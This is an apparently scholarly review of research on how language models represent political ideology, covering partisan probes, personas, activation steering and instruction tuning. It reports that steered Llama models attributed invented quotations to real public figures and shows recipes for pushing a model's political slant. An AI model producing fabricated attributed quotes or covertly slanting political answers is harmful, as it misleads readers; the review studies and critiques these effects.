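Every prompt that Kim and colleagues used to fit their probes asked for a statement by a named politician. Their direction therefore separates the people a model can speak for, and they mostly describe it as the perspective that a text adopts. Tam trained her probe on other people's tweets, so it measures recognition, as does her other test, in which the model correctly named a tweet's party 64.4 per cent of the time. She suggests that even when the model fails to name the party, it uses the partisan signal implicitly, through framing, tone and choice of sources.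 That claim concerns the model's own answers, which neither the probe nor the naming test measured.

A model can voice people's political views very accurately without revealing its own. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, reconstructed the 2021 Czech parliamentary election from a survey of 3,880 people. They turned each person's age, region, income and other details into a short first-person description in Czech, in which "I" was the respondent, not the model. Each description ended with "In the 2021 parliamentary elections, I voted for:". Four OpenAI models returned a probability of voting and a probability for each party. Someone with a 0.8 chance of voting and, if they vote, a 0.5 chance of choosing the party ANO adds 0.4 of a vote to ANO's total. Neruda and colleagues report that the totals came close to the official results.

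### The Mistral mismatch

Kim and colleagues' probes scored Mistral's essays, written for prompts such as "Summarize the debate on" an issue, as slightly conservative (0.143), but raters judged its "I believe that" statements liberal.

The paper describes its rating scale in two opposite directions. Its instructions to GPT-4o, which did most of the rating, define 7 as strongly liberal, while another appendix treats high numbers as conservative. The results make sense only if the researchers reversed the ratings before averaging them. Steering towards the conservative end raised the average, and the sample statements steered that way (from Llama) defend controlled immigration and the "traditional and biblical" definition of marriage. A low average therefore means liberal, and the mismatch isn't a labelling error.

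The more likely explanation is that the two numbers measure different things. The probe reading is an average over every token of an essay. Suppose an essay has 200 tokens arguing for gun control, with an average reading of −0.4, and 200 arguing against it, with an average of 0.7. Its mean is 0.15, close to Mistral's 0.143, although it takes no side. The standard deviation of Mistral's readings was 0.649, more than four times the mean. The raters judged what a first-person statement asserted. Given these differences and the doubt about the probes' zero point, 0.143 is weak evidence that Mistral is conservative. Running the probes over the rated statements would show whether the two methods give different results for the same text.

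Llama 3.1 shows a similar mismatch. *The Neutral Mask* reports that the model wrote balanced text despite the Republican offset in its scores on Tam's 84 prompts. Tam takes this as support for the objection that forced-choice tests may create the left lean that other studies found.

Kozlowski and colleagues provide a partial check on the same Llama model. They collected 360 claims and 300 first-person actions on which they expected liberals and conservatives to disagree. They phrased each claim as an "Is it true that" question and each action as an "I want" statement, and asked for both free-form and yes-or-no answers. Without being told to adopt a viewpoint, the model tended to endorse the liberal items and challenge the conservative ones. So the lean isn't only a product of multiple choice, though a direct question still prompts the model to give a judgement more than Tam's unfinished sentences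 do.

The claims about truth are poor evidence of a political stance, however, because they cover topics such as climate change, Covid-19 and election integrity, where the claim that liberals endorse is often the accurate one. The actions avoid that problem, but the scoring counted practical help as endorsement and refusal as a challenge, so it partly measured what the model will help with.

### Whether a model adapts to its user's party

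Tam's experiments don't test her further claim that Llama infers a user's politics and answers accordingly. She gave the model tweets by members of Congress, not messages from users, one at a time and outside any conversation. The answers changed because she steered the activations herself.

Those pushes may also have been far larger than anything a conversation would cause. In *The Neutral Mask*, the smallest push along the probe's direction moves the partisan score by 6.00, about 36 times the gap between the average Democratic and the average Republican tweet, if Tam computed both on the same scale. The later paper more cautiously presents the adaptation as something that would follow if a model represented its user's party.

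There is some evidence that models can infer people's political views from what they write. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two models on posts from online forums. Both reliably identified the writers' political alignment, even from posts that weren't explicitly political. Accuracy improved when the researchers combined predictions from many posts by the same person and gave more weight to confident ones. The models were asked to make these predictions, so the study doesn't show that a model makes the same inference unprompted, for example while answering a question about cars.

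Explicit guesses can also be vague. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), participants rated a chatbot's guesses about their political views. In one sample, the chatbot inferred a "practical, centrist mindset" from the user's attention to data and health details. In another, it declined to guess because no politics had come up.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) is closer to Tam's claim. It uses ChatGPT, whose memory and custom instructions retain information about a user, and tests how its answers vary with the politics it infers from personas that never state their politics. Comparing answers is the right test of whether a model adapts. To show that the adaptation depends on a partisan direction, a researcher would need an open model. They could ask it the same question after conversations with Democratic and Republican users, check whether its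 activations differ along that direction, and then remove the component along it to see whether the answers converge.

### One's own beliefs and other people's

The clearest evidence that a model can keep two points of view apart comes from research on stories, not politics. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and recorded the activations of every attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct at the last token.

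Each statement had two labels, one for whether Noor would believe it and one for whether it was true in the story. The labels agree if Noor sees the swap and conflict if she doesn't, and the conflicting cases allow a probe to tell them apart. Many heads predicted whether the statement was true. Most did no better than chance on Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80 per cent accuracy, and some heads predicted both.

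Zhu and colleagues describe the label for truth in the story as the model's own belief. This is belief in a limited sense, because any careful reader would agree on where the almond milk is. Noor is wrong because she lacks information, whereas Warren and Paul can know the same facts about a wealth tax and still disagree. The experiment shows that a model can represent a character's belief separately from the facts, but not that it has a separate place for its own opinions.

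It also shows that a successful probe is weak evidence about behaviour. Mistral answered correctly in 95 per cent of the stories where the character saw the change but in only 33 per cent of those where the character missed it, even though some of its heads encoded the relevant belief. Adding a direction for "the character believes this and it is false" raised the 33 per cent to 66 but lowered the 95 to 85. Adding a random direction left the 33 unchanged. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap between answers and actions, where models that correctly predict someone's beliefs don't always act in line with the prediction.

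### What adopting a viewpoint does to activations

Most earlier work treated a persona, the character a model adopts, as a single direction, such as an "assistant axis" along which a model can drift away from its usual role. Kozlowski and colleagues asked whether a persona changes how a model's other concepts relate to each other. One such change was the shift of the political axis towards or away from "good", described earlier.

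The persona also changed where individual words fell. Across 9,493 common words, those nearer the liberal end tended to be nearer "good" under the liberal persona (a correlation of 0.75), as did those nearer the conservative end under the conservative persona (0.79). With an instruction to respond as a helpful AI assistant, the correlation between a word's political position and its closeness to "good" was weak (0.21).

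The changes went beyond praise for one's own side. Under the liberal persona, "collective" had a cosine similarity of 0.35 with "strong" and 0.38 with "successful", but it was almost unrelated to either word under the conservative persona. The similarity between "hard" and "conservative" was 0.39 under the conservative persona and 0.08 under the liberal one.

To check whether this resembles how partisans write, Kozlowski and colleagues trained two small word models from scratch, one on liberal and one on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with about 69 million tokens for each. The differences between these two models correlated at 0.64 on average with the differences between the two personas in the eight large models. The new arrangement also affected behaviour. When the researchers pushed activations along one axis and had the model rate words on another, differences between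 the personas in how closely the axes aligned predicted differences in how much the ratings shifted, with a correlation of 0.69.

This is strong evidence about voicing, because a one-sentence instruction changes how the model relates political and moral ideas to one another, as well as how it words its answers. The study also bears out the earlier worry that a probe trained in one context can mislead in another. Kozlowski and colleagues trained a probe on uncontroversial facts, with no persona, and applied it to contested claims that liberals tend to endorse. The median probability of "true" was 86 per cent by default, 98 per cent under the liberal persona and well below 50 per cent under the conservative one. The probe stayed accurate on ordinary facts under every persona, but its reading on contested claims depended on the persona.

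### What holding a view could mean

People who hold a view usually do more than answer consistently. They can defend the view, act on it when nobody asks, feel committed to it and hide it. Nobody has a good test for commitment or sincerity in a language model, but researchers can test whether a position is a stable default, meaning that it appears across wordings, formats and languages without any instruction to adopt it. A stricter test would also check whether the position affects other work, such as which sources a model picks for a summary. Whether the position withstands pressure shows how deep the slant goes.

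The role-play account, which Murray Shanahan and others set out in 2023, gives reason to think that a language model holds no political view behind the ones it voices. On this account, the model produces text for characters, and the helpful assistant is its default character. A lean in the assistant's answers belongs to that character, much as support for a wealth tax belongs to the Warren character. The account explains why a short instruction can reverse a model's answers, and it fits Kozlowski and colleagues' results well. The lean still matters, because the assistant is the character that users meet.

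A rival picture has all the characters as masks on one underlying agent. If that agent had preferences, some trace of them should appear under every persona. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such a trace. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a piece of fiction, and recorded which one the model chose to do. From many choices they gave each task a score for how strongly the model preferred it. In a simple version of such a model, the chance of choosing task 1 over task 2 is

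P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)))

so scores of 1.2 and 0.2 imply that the model picks task 1 about 73 per cent of the time.

They trained a linear probe to predict these scores from activations. On tasks it hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. It predicted the scores better than a probe fitted to a separate model that encodes only a text's content, so a task's topic doesn't fully explain the result. Importantly, the scores came from the model's own choices, not from facts about other people.

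By default, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 lower on average than harmless versions of the same tasks. When Gemma was told to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful versions 1.15 higher. The content-only probe didn't reverse in this way. The direction that had tracked the assistant's preferences was now tracking the preferences of the evil character.

Across seven personas, a probe trained on one predicted another's choices better than assuming the two agreed. But the assistant's probe correlated with the evil character's preferences at only 0.243, and each probe was biased towards the persona it was trained on. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences that persist across personas, as the role-play account predicts. However, this is one study of mostly non-political tasks, and it could have missed weak ones.

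In Kozlowski and colleagues' tests, Llama rarely denied climate change even when playing a conservative Republican, which might be a trace of a view the model itself holds. Its default character may have influenced the answers, or the model may have been reluctant to state a falsehood in any role. The portrayal may also have been accurate, since many conservatives accept that the climate is changing. On present evidence, a model's "own view" is best understood as the stable answers of its default character.

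### How to isolate a model's own stance

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Tam took labels from the model's own positions, but Gilg and colleagues' design shows how to do it. A researcher would pair opposing statements on many policy questions and ask the model, without a persona, which it would rather endorse. Each pair would appear in both orders and with several wordings, and the model could decline to choose. To check that the choices aren't products of the format, readers who don't know which model they are rating would also rate free-form answers. A probe trained on scores from the choices would measure stance. A second probe, trained on the same activations to predict which party each statement comes from, would measure recognition.

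The two probes must be able to disagree, as the two labels did when Noor missed the swap. If the model prefers the left-wing statement in all 50 pairs, the stance labels are the party labels with the signs reversed, and no analysis could tell the probes apart. The study needs either issues on which the model's default position is not on its usual side, such as Mistral Large's conservative position on policing, or copies of one model trained towards different positions.

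The questions should also concern values more than facts. Gilg and colleagues' preference probe separated true from false statements, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma. A model that prefers true statements would seem to hold a party's views on any question where that party had the facts right.

The researcher would then give the model the conservative persona and read both probes again. The recognition probe should give the same answer as before, because a conservative statement is still conservative. If the stance probe reverses, it is following the active character. If part of its reading stays the same under every persona, that part is the best candidate for a view that belongs to the model and not to a role. Finally, the researcher would push activations along the stance direction. This should change the model's default answer on the wealth tax but not its ability to tell Warren's tweets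 from Paul's or to write a convincing statement for either of them.

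## Steering political stance by changing activations

Several research groups have used data about other people's politics, such as lawmakers' names or partisan tweets, to find a direction in a model's activations. They then added that direction to the activations and examined what the model wrote about abortion, taxes or immigration. This changes the model's expressed stance, sometimes to its opposite, but it also has unintended effects. The results are weaker evidence of how a model normally forms its answers than the more dramatic examples suggest.

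### How to compute a push

Kim and colleagues adapted a method called inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and others published in 2023 as a way to get more truthful answers from a model. The probe's weights θ now serve as the direction of the push. At each token the model generates, the method replaces an attention head's output x with

x′ = x + α × σ × θ

Here α is the steering strength and σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations, so the push is larger at heads whose activations vary more. A positive α pushes towards the conservative end and a negative α towards the liberal end.

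Suppose a head's output is x = (−2, 5, −1), its σ is 0.5 and θ = (0.06, 0, 0.08). With α = 20, the added vector is 20 × 0.5 × θ = (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the new output is (−1.4, 5, −0.2). The probe's score for this head rises from −0.2 to −0.1, and every later layer computes from the changed output. Kim and colleagues made this kind of change at the K heads whose probes best predicted ideology, with K between 16 and 96.

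Other studies find the direction differently. In the formulas below, h is the residual stream at one layer, m_L and m_R are the average activations for left-wing and right-wing texts, and d is a direction of length 1.

| Method | New activation | Source of the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | x + α × σ × θ | A probe that predicts a political label |
| Contrastive difference | h + α × (m_R − m_L) | The gap between the two averages |
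| Centre of mass | x + α × σ × v, where v is m_R − m_L scaled to length 1 | The same gap, computed separately for each attention head |
| Ablation | h − (h · d) × d | Any of these, scaled to length 1 |

The mean-difference direction did much worse than a trained probe at sorting tweets, but it has an advantage for steering. In the earlier two-number example, the probe relied almost entirely on the first number, so adding its weights would raise only that number. Adding the difference between the averages would raise both, which moves the activation towards where Republican tweets are. Gurgurov and colleagues, who used the centre-of-mass method, cite Li and others' finding that it steers better than probe weights.

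Values of α aren't comparable across papers. In the centre-of-mass formula, v has length 1 and σ is the standard deviation of the activations along v, so α = 25 moves a head's output by 25 standard deviations. In Kim and colleagues' formula, θ can have any length, so α = 25 doesn't necessarily move the output by 25 standard deviations.

### Essays on nine issues

Kim and colleagues asked their three chat models for a short statement on each of nine issues, including abortion, immigration, free speech and trust in science. They tried seven values of the steering strength α, from −30 to 30, and six values of K. They generated one statement for each combination of model, issue, α and K, for a total of 1,134.

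GPT-4o rated every essay on a seven-point scale from conservative to liberal. To check these ratings, Kim and colleagues compared them with the average ratings of three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans. The agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the check covered only 21 essays, all from Llama. If the 0.91 behaves like an ordinary correlation, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.96. The check also doesn't show whether GPT-4o rates essays from Mistral and Vicuna equally well.

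Larger values of α made the text more conservative in all three models. The correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.607 for Llama, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. These figures cover only the 189 essays per model from runs that pushed 64, 80 or 96 heads; pushing fewer heads had less effect. Squaring the correlations shows that α accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in Llama's ratings and about 15 per cent in the other two models. The pushes therefore moved the average slant reliably, but α was a poor predictor of the slant of any single essay from Mistral or Vicuna.

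The effect was positive on all nine issues and most reliable on immigration and abortion. Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold a wider range of positions on those two than on free speech or trust in science, which would leave more room to shift the model's stance. Even on a divisive issue, a steered essay could contradict itself. One Llama essay with α = 20 first says that everyone should be able to marry the person of their choice, regardless of gender, and then that marriage is between a man and a woman. Steering seems to have changed the essay's stance partway through without removing Llama's default position.

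The effect of steering depended heavily on which layers were changed. In Llama, steering heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540, while steering heads from layer 22 onwards gave −0.022, which is essentially no effect. The later layers still contain information about ideology, since the seventh-best head in Llama for predicting it is in layer 26, with a score of 0.84. How well a head predicts ideology is therefore a poor guide to whether steering it will change what the model writes.

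Kim and colleagues also tested steering on two events from after September 2022, when Llama 2's main training data end. They gave Llama a neutral list of facts about a 2024 law promoting nuclear energy and another about the 2023 United Auto Workers strike, and asked for its opinion on each. Over 21 essays per event, the steering strength α correlated with slant at 0.479 for the law and 0.470 for the strike. Both correlations only just pass the usual test of significance, which requires about 0.43 for 21 essays. In the published examples, Llama supported the nuclear law whether it was steered left or right, but gave different reasons. The leftward essay praised the benefits for the climate and marginalised communities, and the rightward one praised independence from Russian and Chinese energy. This is more impressive than a reversal, because Llama can't have memorised how each party argued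 about that law.

### Questionnaires, other languages and other tasks

Gurgurov and colleagues measured stance with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The test gives a score from −10 to 10 on each of two axes, an economic one and a social one that runs from libertarian to authoritarian. They first gave the test to seven unsteered instruction-tuned models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the prompt.

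Larger models were generally further towards the libertarian left than smaller ones from the same family. Positions also varied by language, and English answers were among the furthest left. In Turkish, the smaller version of the multilingual model Aya-Expanse was on the authoritarian right and the larger version was near the centre.

The steering experiment used only Llama 3.1 8B and five languages, and the directions came entirely from English texts. Steering 256 of the model's 1,024 attention heads with α = 25 moved its English answers towards the intended side under all 11 wordings. The same directions also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so the directions can't depend only on English vocabulary.

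These shifts made the model fail to give usable answers to some questions, far more often in some languages than in others. The table gives the average number of failures out of 62 questions.

| Language | No steering | α = 20, conservative | α = 20, liberal | α = 30, conservative | α = 30, liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.5 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
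| Romanian | 2.9 | 19.5 | 2.2 | 37.1 | 34.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| French | 8.2 | 19.6 | 5.2 | 10.5 | 10.3 |

Steering barely degraded the English answers. In Romanian, the strongest conservative steering left about 25 usable answers, so the model's measured position is based on less than half of the test. The damage also depended on the direction of steering. Turkish answers broke down under liberal steering but not under conservative steering, while Romanian showed the opposite pattern at α = 20. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the model had less training data in some languages. That might explain why Romanian answers degraded more than English ones, but not why the direction matters.

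*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) tested whether directions that change a model's opinions also affect how it does other political tasks. Zhang steered a model along directions that predict DW-NOMINATE scores, then had it detect bias in text, simulate people's votes, and rewrite biased text to make it neutral. The directions generalised well to detecting bias and less well to simulating votes. Steering also affected liberal and conservative outputs differently, and Zhang suggests the training data and later alignment training as possible reasons.

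Zhang concludes that models encode ideology in several partly separate structures. The gap between the tasks could also have a simpler cause. Prompts for simulated voters usually include details such as age, region or party, which may outweigh the steering. Either way, the result on bias detection suggests that a model with a political leaning, steered or not, may also judge bias in texts differently.

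### Opposite answers from one layer

Tam changed the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct only at layer 18. She wrote 150 prompts on contested issues, most of them unfinished sentences such as "Medicare for All would", for the model to complete. Her changes were 15 to 30 per cent as long as the activation itself. An activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1.6 per cent of its length, so even her smallest change was nearly ten times that size.

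Some completions took the opposite position when the direction of the push changed. A 15 per cent push to the left produced text calling Medicare for All "more equitable and effective", while an equal push to the right produced text calling it "a nightmare for taxpayers". On a 15-dollar minimum wage, the leftward text cited an Economic Policy Institute study on gains for 41 million workers, and the rightward text cited a study from the libertarian Cato Institute on a cost of 1,200 dollars a year to the average family.

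In other cases, steering changed the register of the text but not its position. Steering left and steering right both produced opposition to repealing Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law. The leftward version quoted a Democratic senator, and the rightward one cited medical associations.

Tam calls the changes systematic and predictable, but the paper supports this with examples and doesn't report how many of the 150 prompts reversed. Of her five main examples, two reverse as intended, a third changes its description of Bernie Sanders from a champion of the working class to "the radical left", and the Obamacare example keeps the same position. The fifth, on adding seats to the Supreme Court, appears to go the wrong way. Republicans were the main opponents of that idea in 2020, but the leftward text called it a grave threat to democracy. The rightward text called it a power grab by Trump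 and then argued that a law setting the number of justices at 13 would be constitutional. Having people rate all 150 pairs without knowing which text was pushed in which direction would show how typical these cases are.

Ablating the partisan component gave uneven results. The Sanders prompt produced a bland biography, but the text on Medicare for All leaned right, describing it as a step back for patient care, and the text on repealing Obamacare leaned left, with a warning of a public health crisis.

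Tam offers three explanations for the lean that remains after ablation. Training may have spread the lean throughout the model's weights, so that no single direction contains it. Partisanship may occupy several directions, of which ablation removed one. Or layers after layer 18 may rebuild the signal from other information.

A fourth possibility is that ablation hardly changed anything, because it subtracts only the partisan component already present. If the scores in *The Neutral Mask* are all on one scale, removing that component from the average Democratic tweet is a change about 70 times smaller than the weakest push. The ablated text may then be close to what Llama would have written anyway. Tam's published examples don't include the unsteered completions, so readers can't check this.

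### Pushes that the last layers undo

In Llama 3 8B, Hu and colleagues shifted the activations at one layer and examined how the activations for left-wing and right-wing economic statements changed at a later layer. Shifts at middle layers worked best, while those at very early or very late layers either moved the activations far outside their normal range or barely changed them. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that late shifts have no effect. After a leftward shift at layer 15, the activations for both kinds of statement moved layer by layer towards the usual position of those for left-wing statements.

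The researchers then steered layers 15 to 25 of Mistral-7B together and asked it whether raising taxes on the rich to provide for the poor has a positive or a negative social impact. To see how the answer formed, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to show which word the model would predict if that layer were the last. Without steering, the likely answer was "positive", and steering left strengthened it. When they steered right, the predictions moved towards "negative" across the layers, but "subject" replaced it in the last two. That token would begin the word "subjective" in an answer such as "This is a subjective question". In Llama 3 8B, the prediction of "neutral" grew stronger whenever the steering contradicted the statement the model was reading.

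Hu and colleagues call this guardrail behaviour, a term from a 2024 study in which models behaved similarly when asked to guess a user's gender. They conclude that a model's expressed opinions don't always match its internal intentions. The guardrail explanation is plausible, since chat training teaches models to avoid taking sides, and a late correction is one way this could work. The claim about intentions is too strong. The word "negative" appeared in the middle layers because the researchers had pushed the activations that way, so it isn't evidence that Mistral was hiding a view. The published example also covers only one statement, and Hu and colleagues don't report how often the model overrode a push.

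Steering failed on some topics, including healthcare. Hu and colleagues suspect the cause is their data, which came mostly from American news. A direction learned from the American debate over private and public insurance may not match what "left" and "right" mean in countries where universal care is normal.

### Side effects

The most obvious side effect of strong steering is incoherent text. Kim and colleagues tested steering strengths (α) from −50 to 50 and had GPT-4o judge whether each essay was coherent. In every model, fewer than 40 per cent of essays passed when α was above 30 or below −30. At α = −50, Mistral answered a request about abortion with a remark on healthcare and then repeated the words "or are not able to work" until it reached its length limit.

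The range of usable steering strengths can be narrow. Hu and colleagues steered Mistral to the right and asked it whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. At a strength of 1.5, the answer mildly supported inheritance in garbled grammar. At 2 it was fluent and enthusiastic, and at 2.5 it was a string of phrases such as "agree with the view that" and "fully support". Most of those phrases express agreement, and hardly any are about markets. The direction may therefore have included a general tendency to agree, which would also make an answer about inheritance sound more right-wing.

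Kim and colleagues found that steering the model left also produced much longer essays than steering it right, particularly on gun control and climate change. In one of their examples, the leftward essay on the car workers' strike is a full paragraph, while the rightward one is a single sentence calling the strike unnecessary. They suggest that liberals and conservatives may argue in different styles. Alternatively, the steering direction may partly control how much the model writes.

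Research on steering in general makes that second explanation more likely. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built directions for 67 behaviours, from explaining in depth to detecting harmful requests, in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each direction, they found the range of strengths that left the text intact and steered at five strengths within it on 96 prompts. Another model scored every output from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They measured side effects as the slope of each score against steering strength.

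Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs of behaviours affected each other. Steering along a typical direction changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, usually by 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random directions changed scores by about 0.007. A trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64 per cent of the variance in these side effects. The seven groups of behaviours don't include politics, so applying these results to a partisan direction is an inference, but steering towards a partisan stance could easily make a model more or less talkative too.

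The most worrying side effect in Tam's experiments is invented evidence. Her weakest rightward steering produced a quotation attributed to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks that cited a made-up tax increase of 20 to 30 per cent. Leftward steering produced a claim that Barack Obama had called Supreme Court expansion a grave threat at a fundraiser. The model also attributed invented statements to Anthony Fauci and Rochelle Walensky when steered left, and to the doctor Marc Siegel when steered right. The people are real, but Tam couldn't trace the statements to anything they had said. A reader would find such text harder to dismiss than an unsourced opinion, since it seems to come with a source.

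It is less clear whether steering caused the inventions. The ablated text on the Supreme Court also had a made-up byline with law professor Jonathan Turley's name, a date and a time. Many of Tam's prompts are unfinished sentences, which Llama may complete in the style of a news article, including quotations. The pushes probably affected whose names appeared, but without counting the invented quotations in unsteered completions, it is impossible to tell whether the pushes made them more common.

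The pushes also changed answers to some questions that don't mention politics. Asked what the American Dream means today, Llama wrote about the author Ta-Nehisi Coates and the treatment of people of colour after a leftward push, and about an episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour* after a rightward one. Asked for the best places to move to, it named Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle after a leftward push, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa after a rightward one. Its answers about cars and home energy showed no political difference.

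Tam concludes that the direction matters only where a topic is culturally loaded, but one of her examples fits this less well. After a rightward push, the model answered a question about the biggest challenge facing young people by listing affordable housing and jobs that pay a living wage, which is not a typically conservative answer. Any large push can change the wording of a completion, so a comparison with random pushes of the same size would be useful here too.

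### Forecasting what else a push will change

Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between a steering direction and other directions in the model is a poor predictor of side effects. People commonly use it to check a direction before steering, assuming that a cosine near zero with the direction for refusing harmful requests, for example, means that steering will leave refusals unchanged. Similarity explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects, and similarity to the refusal direction didn't predict the effect on refusals.

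Part of the reason is that steering towards each of two traits can affect the other in opposite ways. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict this difference.

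Their alternative needs no steering. They collect ordinary text from the model, train a probe r for each behaviour at a later layer, and fit a table of weights W that predicts the later layer's activation from the earlier one's. For a steering direction v, the forecast for a behaviour is

(W v) · r

Suppose the steering vector is v = (1, 0) and the probe for refusals is r = (0, 1). Their dot product is zero, so the usual check detects no problem. But if the layers between the steering and the probe turn v into (0.6, 0.8), its dot product with r, the forecast, is 0.8, and steering should increase refusals.

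In its strongest forecasts, this method got the direction of the side effect right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting which effects would be largest than a list of the behaviours that usually change most. It needs only one or two thousand ordinary texts per model, while measuring all the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered texts. Before steering a model along a partisan direction, someone could train probes for essay length, refusals and invented sources to get at least a rough warning of side effects.

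### What a successful push proves

Belinkov warned that a probe can find information in a model that the model doesn't use. Steering tests for an effect on the output by changing the activation directly. If the output changes, later layers respond to the direction, but this doesn't show that the model relies on it without the intervention. Tam takes the match between the direction and its effects to show "a genuine feature of the model's computation", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

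Suppose a model's answer on gun control depends on the sum of two numbers in its activations. The first represents the politics of the person whose text it is reading or in whose voice it is writing. It is −2 for a Democrat, 2 for a Republican and 0 when nobody's politics are involved. The second represents the stance of the model's default character and is always −1. The model answers in favour of gun control if the sum is negative and against it if the sum is positive.

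When a user simply asks the question, the sum is 0 − 1 = −1, and the model favours gun control. A probe trained on lawmakers' names finds the first number. Adding 3 to that number brings the sum to 2 and reverses the answer, so the steering experiment succeeds. Ablating it changes nothing, because it was already 0. In this model, changing the direction can control the answer completely, even though the direction does not contribute to the model's ordinary lean.

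Nobody has shown that Llama works this way, but it would explain why Tam's pushes had large effects and why a lean remained after ablation. Tam herself proposes that the model has several partisan directions, which would also explain both results. Telling the two explanations apart would require ablating the direction at every layer on many prompts and measuring whether the lean shrinks compared with unsteered text.

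Gurgurov and colleagues also shifted each head's activation by 20 to 30 standard deviations, while ordinary text rarely shifts one by more than three or four, so the model may have responded in ways that it never does in normal use. A fairer test would stay within the normal range. A researcher could have the model answer a question as a conservative Republican, record the activation's component along the partisan direction, and substitute that value when the model answers as the default assistant. If this change alone moved the answer most of the way to the Republican's, the direction would have a large effect on the model's answers whenever it adopts a political role. If the answer barely changed, the role must affect answers mainly through something else.

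The other missing control is steering with random directions of the same size, which neither Kim and colleagues nor Tam reports for political stance. Zhu and colleagues included this control in their work on beliefs in stories, where it had no effect, and Ong and colleagues' random directions had almost no effect on average. Random directions are therefore unlikely to move stance as consistently as Kim and colleagues' probes did in Llama, but they might still account for some of the odder changes in individual completions.

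Even with these gaps, steering provides evidence that probing couldn't. A probe trained on lawmakers' names might have succeeded by detecting a correlated trait such as a member's home region or sex. There is no obvious reason why steering along a direction for home region would change what a model writes about abortion, let alone about a nuclear energy law passed after its training. Steering along Kim and colleagues' direction changed both, so the direction must be connected to political positions in some way. It could still be a direction for party, because a model that writes more like a Republican will also write more conservatively on most issues.

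Kim and colleagues learned their direction from prompts in which the model spoke as politicians, then steered along it while the model completed a sentence beginning "I believe that". The simplest reading is that steering changed who "I" referred to, from the default assistant to someone more like a senator from one party or the other. The result is therefore strong evidence about how models voice political positions, but limited evidence about the model's own views. To learn where the assistant's own lean comes from, researchers would have to find something whose removal eliminates it, and Tam's ablations haven't done so.

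## What instruction tuning does to partisan representations

Kim and colleagues, Gurgurov and colleagues and Tam all steered models that were already instruction-tuned, so those steering experiments can't show whether the partisan direction existed before tuning or what tuning did to it. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Meta, the model's developer, tuned it in several rounds. It trained the model on example answers, had it generate several answers and kept the best for further training, and then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable than the rejected one. Tam concludes that this process leaves the model's partisan structure in place but disconnects it from what the model writes.

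### The same 84 prompts before and after tuning

Tam wrote 84 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences. Some were about disputed issues ("Abortion access in America should be"), and others were about history, science or everyday life ("The best way to cook a steak is"). She gave each prompt to both models, recorded the residual stream at layer 18 and projected it onto the partisan direction she had learned from congressional tweets. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

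| | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Different features active across all prompts | 706 | 244 |

The base model often wrote as a partisan, but not always for the same party. It completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of that conservative think tank and "The ACLU fights for" in the voice of that civil liberties group. It called Medicare for All "a disaster for the American people" and Trump's presidency "a disaster for the environment". The instruct model described the Heritage Foundation from the outside and listed its positions. On abortion, it gave arguments for each side. The two models gave similar advice about steak, a nonpolitical topic.

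The Heritage Foundation prompt accounts for much of the base model's range. Its score of 1.253 is nearly five standard deviations above the mean, and without it the standard deviation would fall from 0.235 to about 0.20. That is still almost three times the instruct model's, so the narrowing doesn't depend on this one prompt. The scores moved closer together after instruction tuning, but their mean moved further from zero, from 0.101 to 0.169, so Tam's description of them as compressed towards the centre is only partly accurate.

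### Measuring a base model with an instruct model's probe

Tam learned both the direction and the sparse autoencoder's dictionary from the instruct model, which makes the base model's scores hard to interpret. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and partisanship lay along (1, 0) in the base model but along (0.8, 0.6) after tuning. A base-model activation of (0, 5) would have no partisan component but would score 3 on the tuned model's direction. If the second number tracked formality, prompts that differed only in formality would appear to differ in partisanship.

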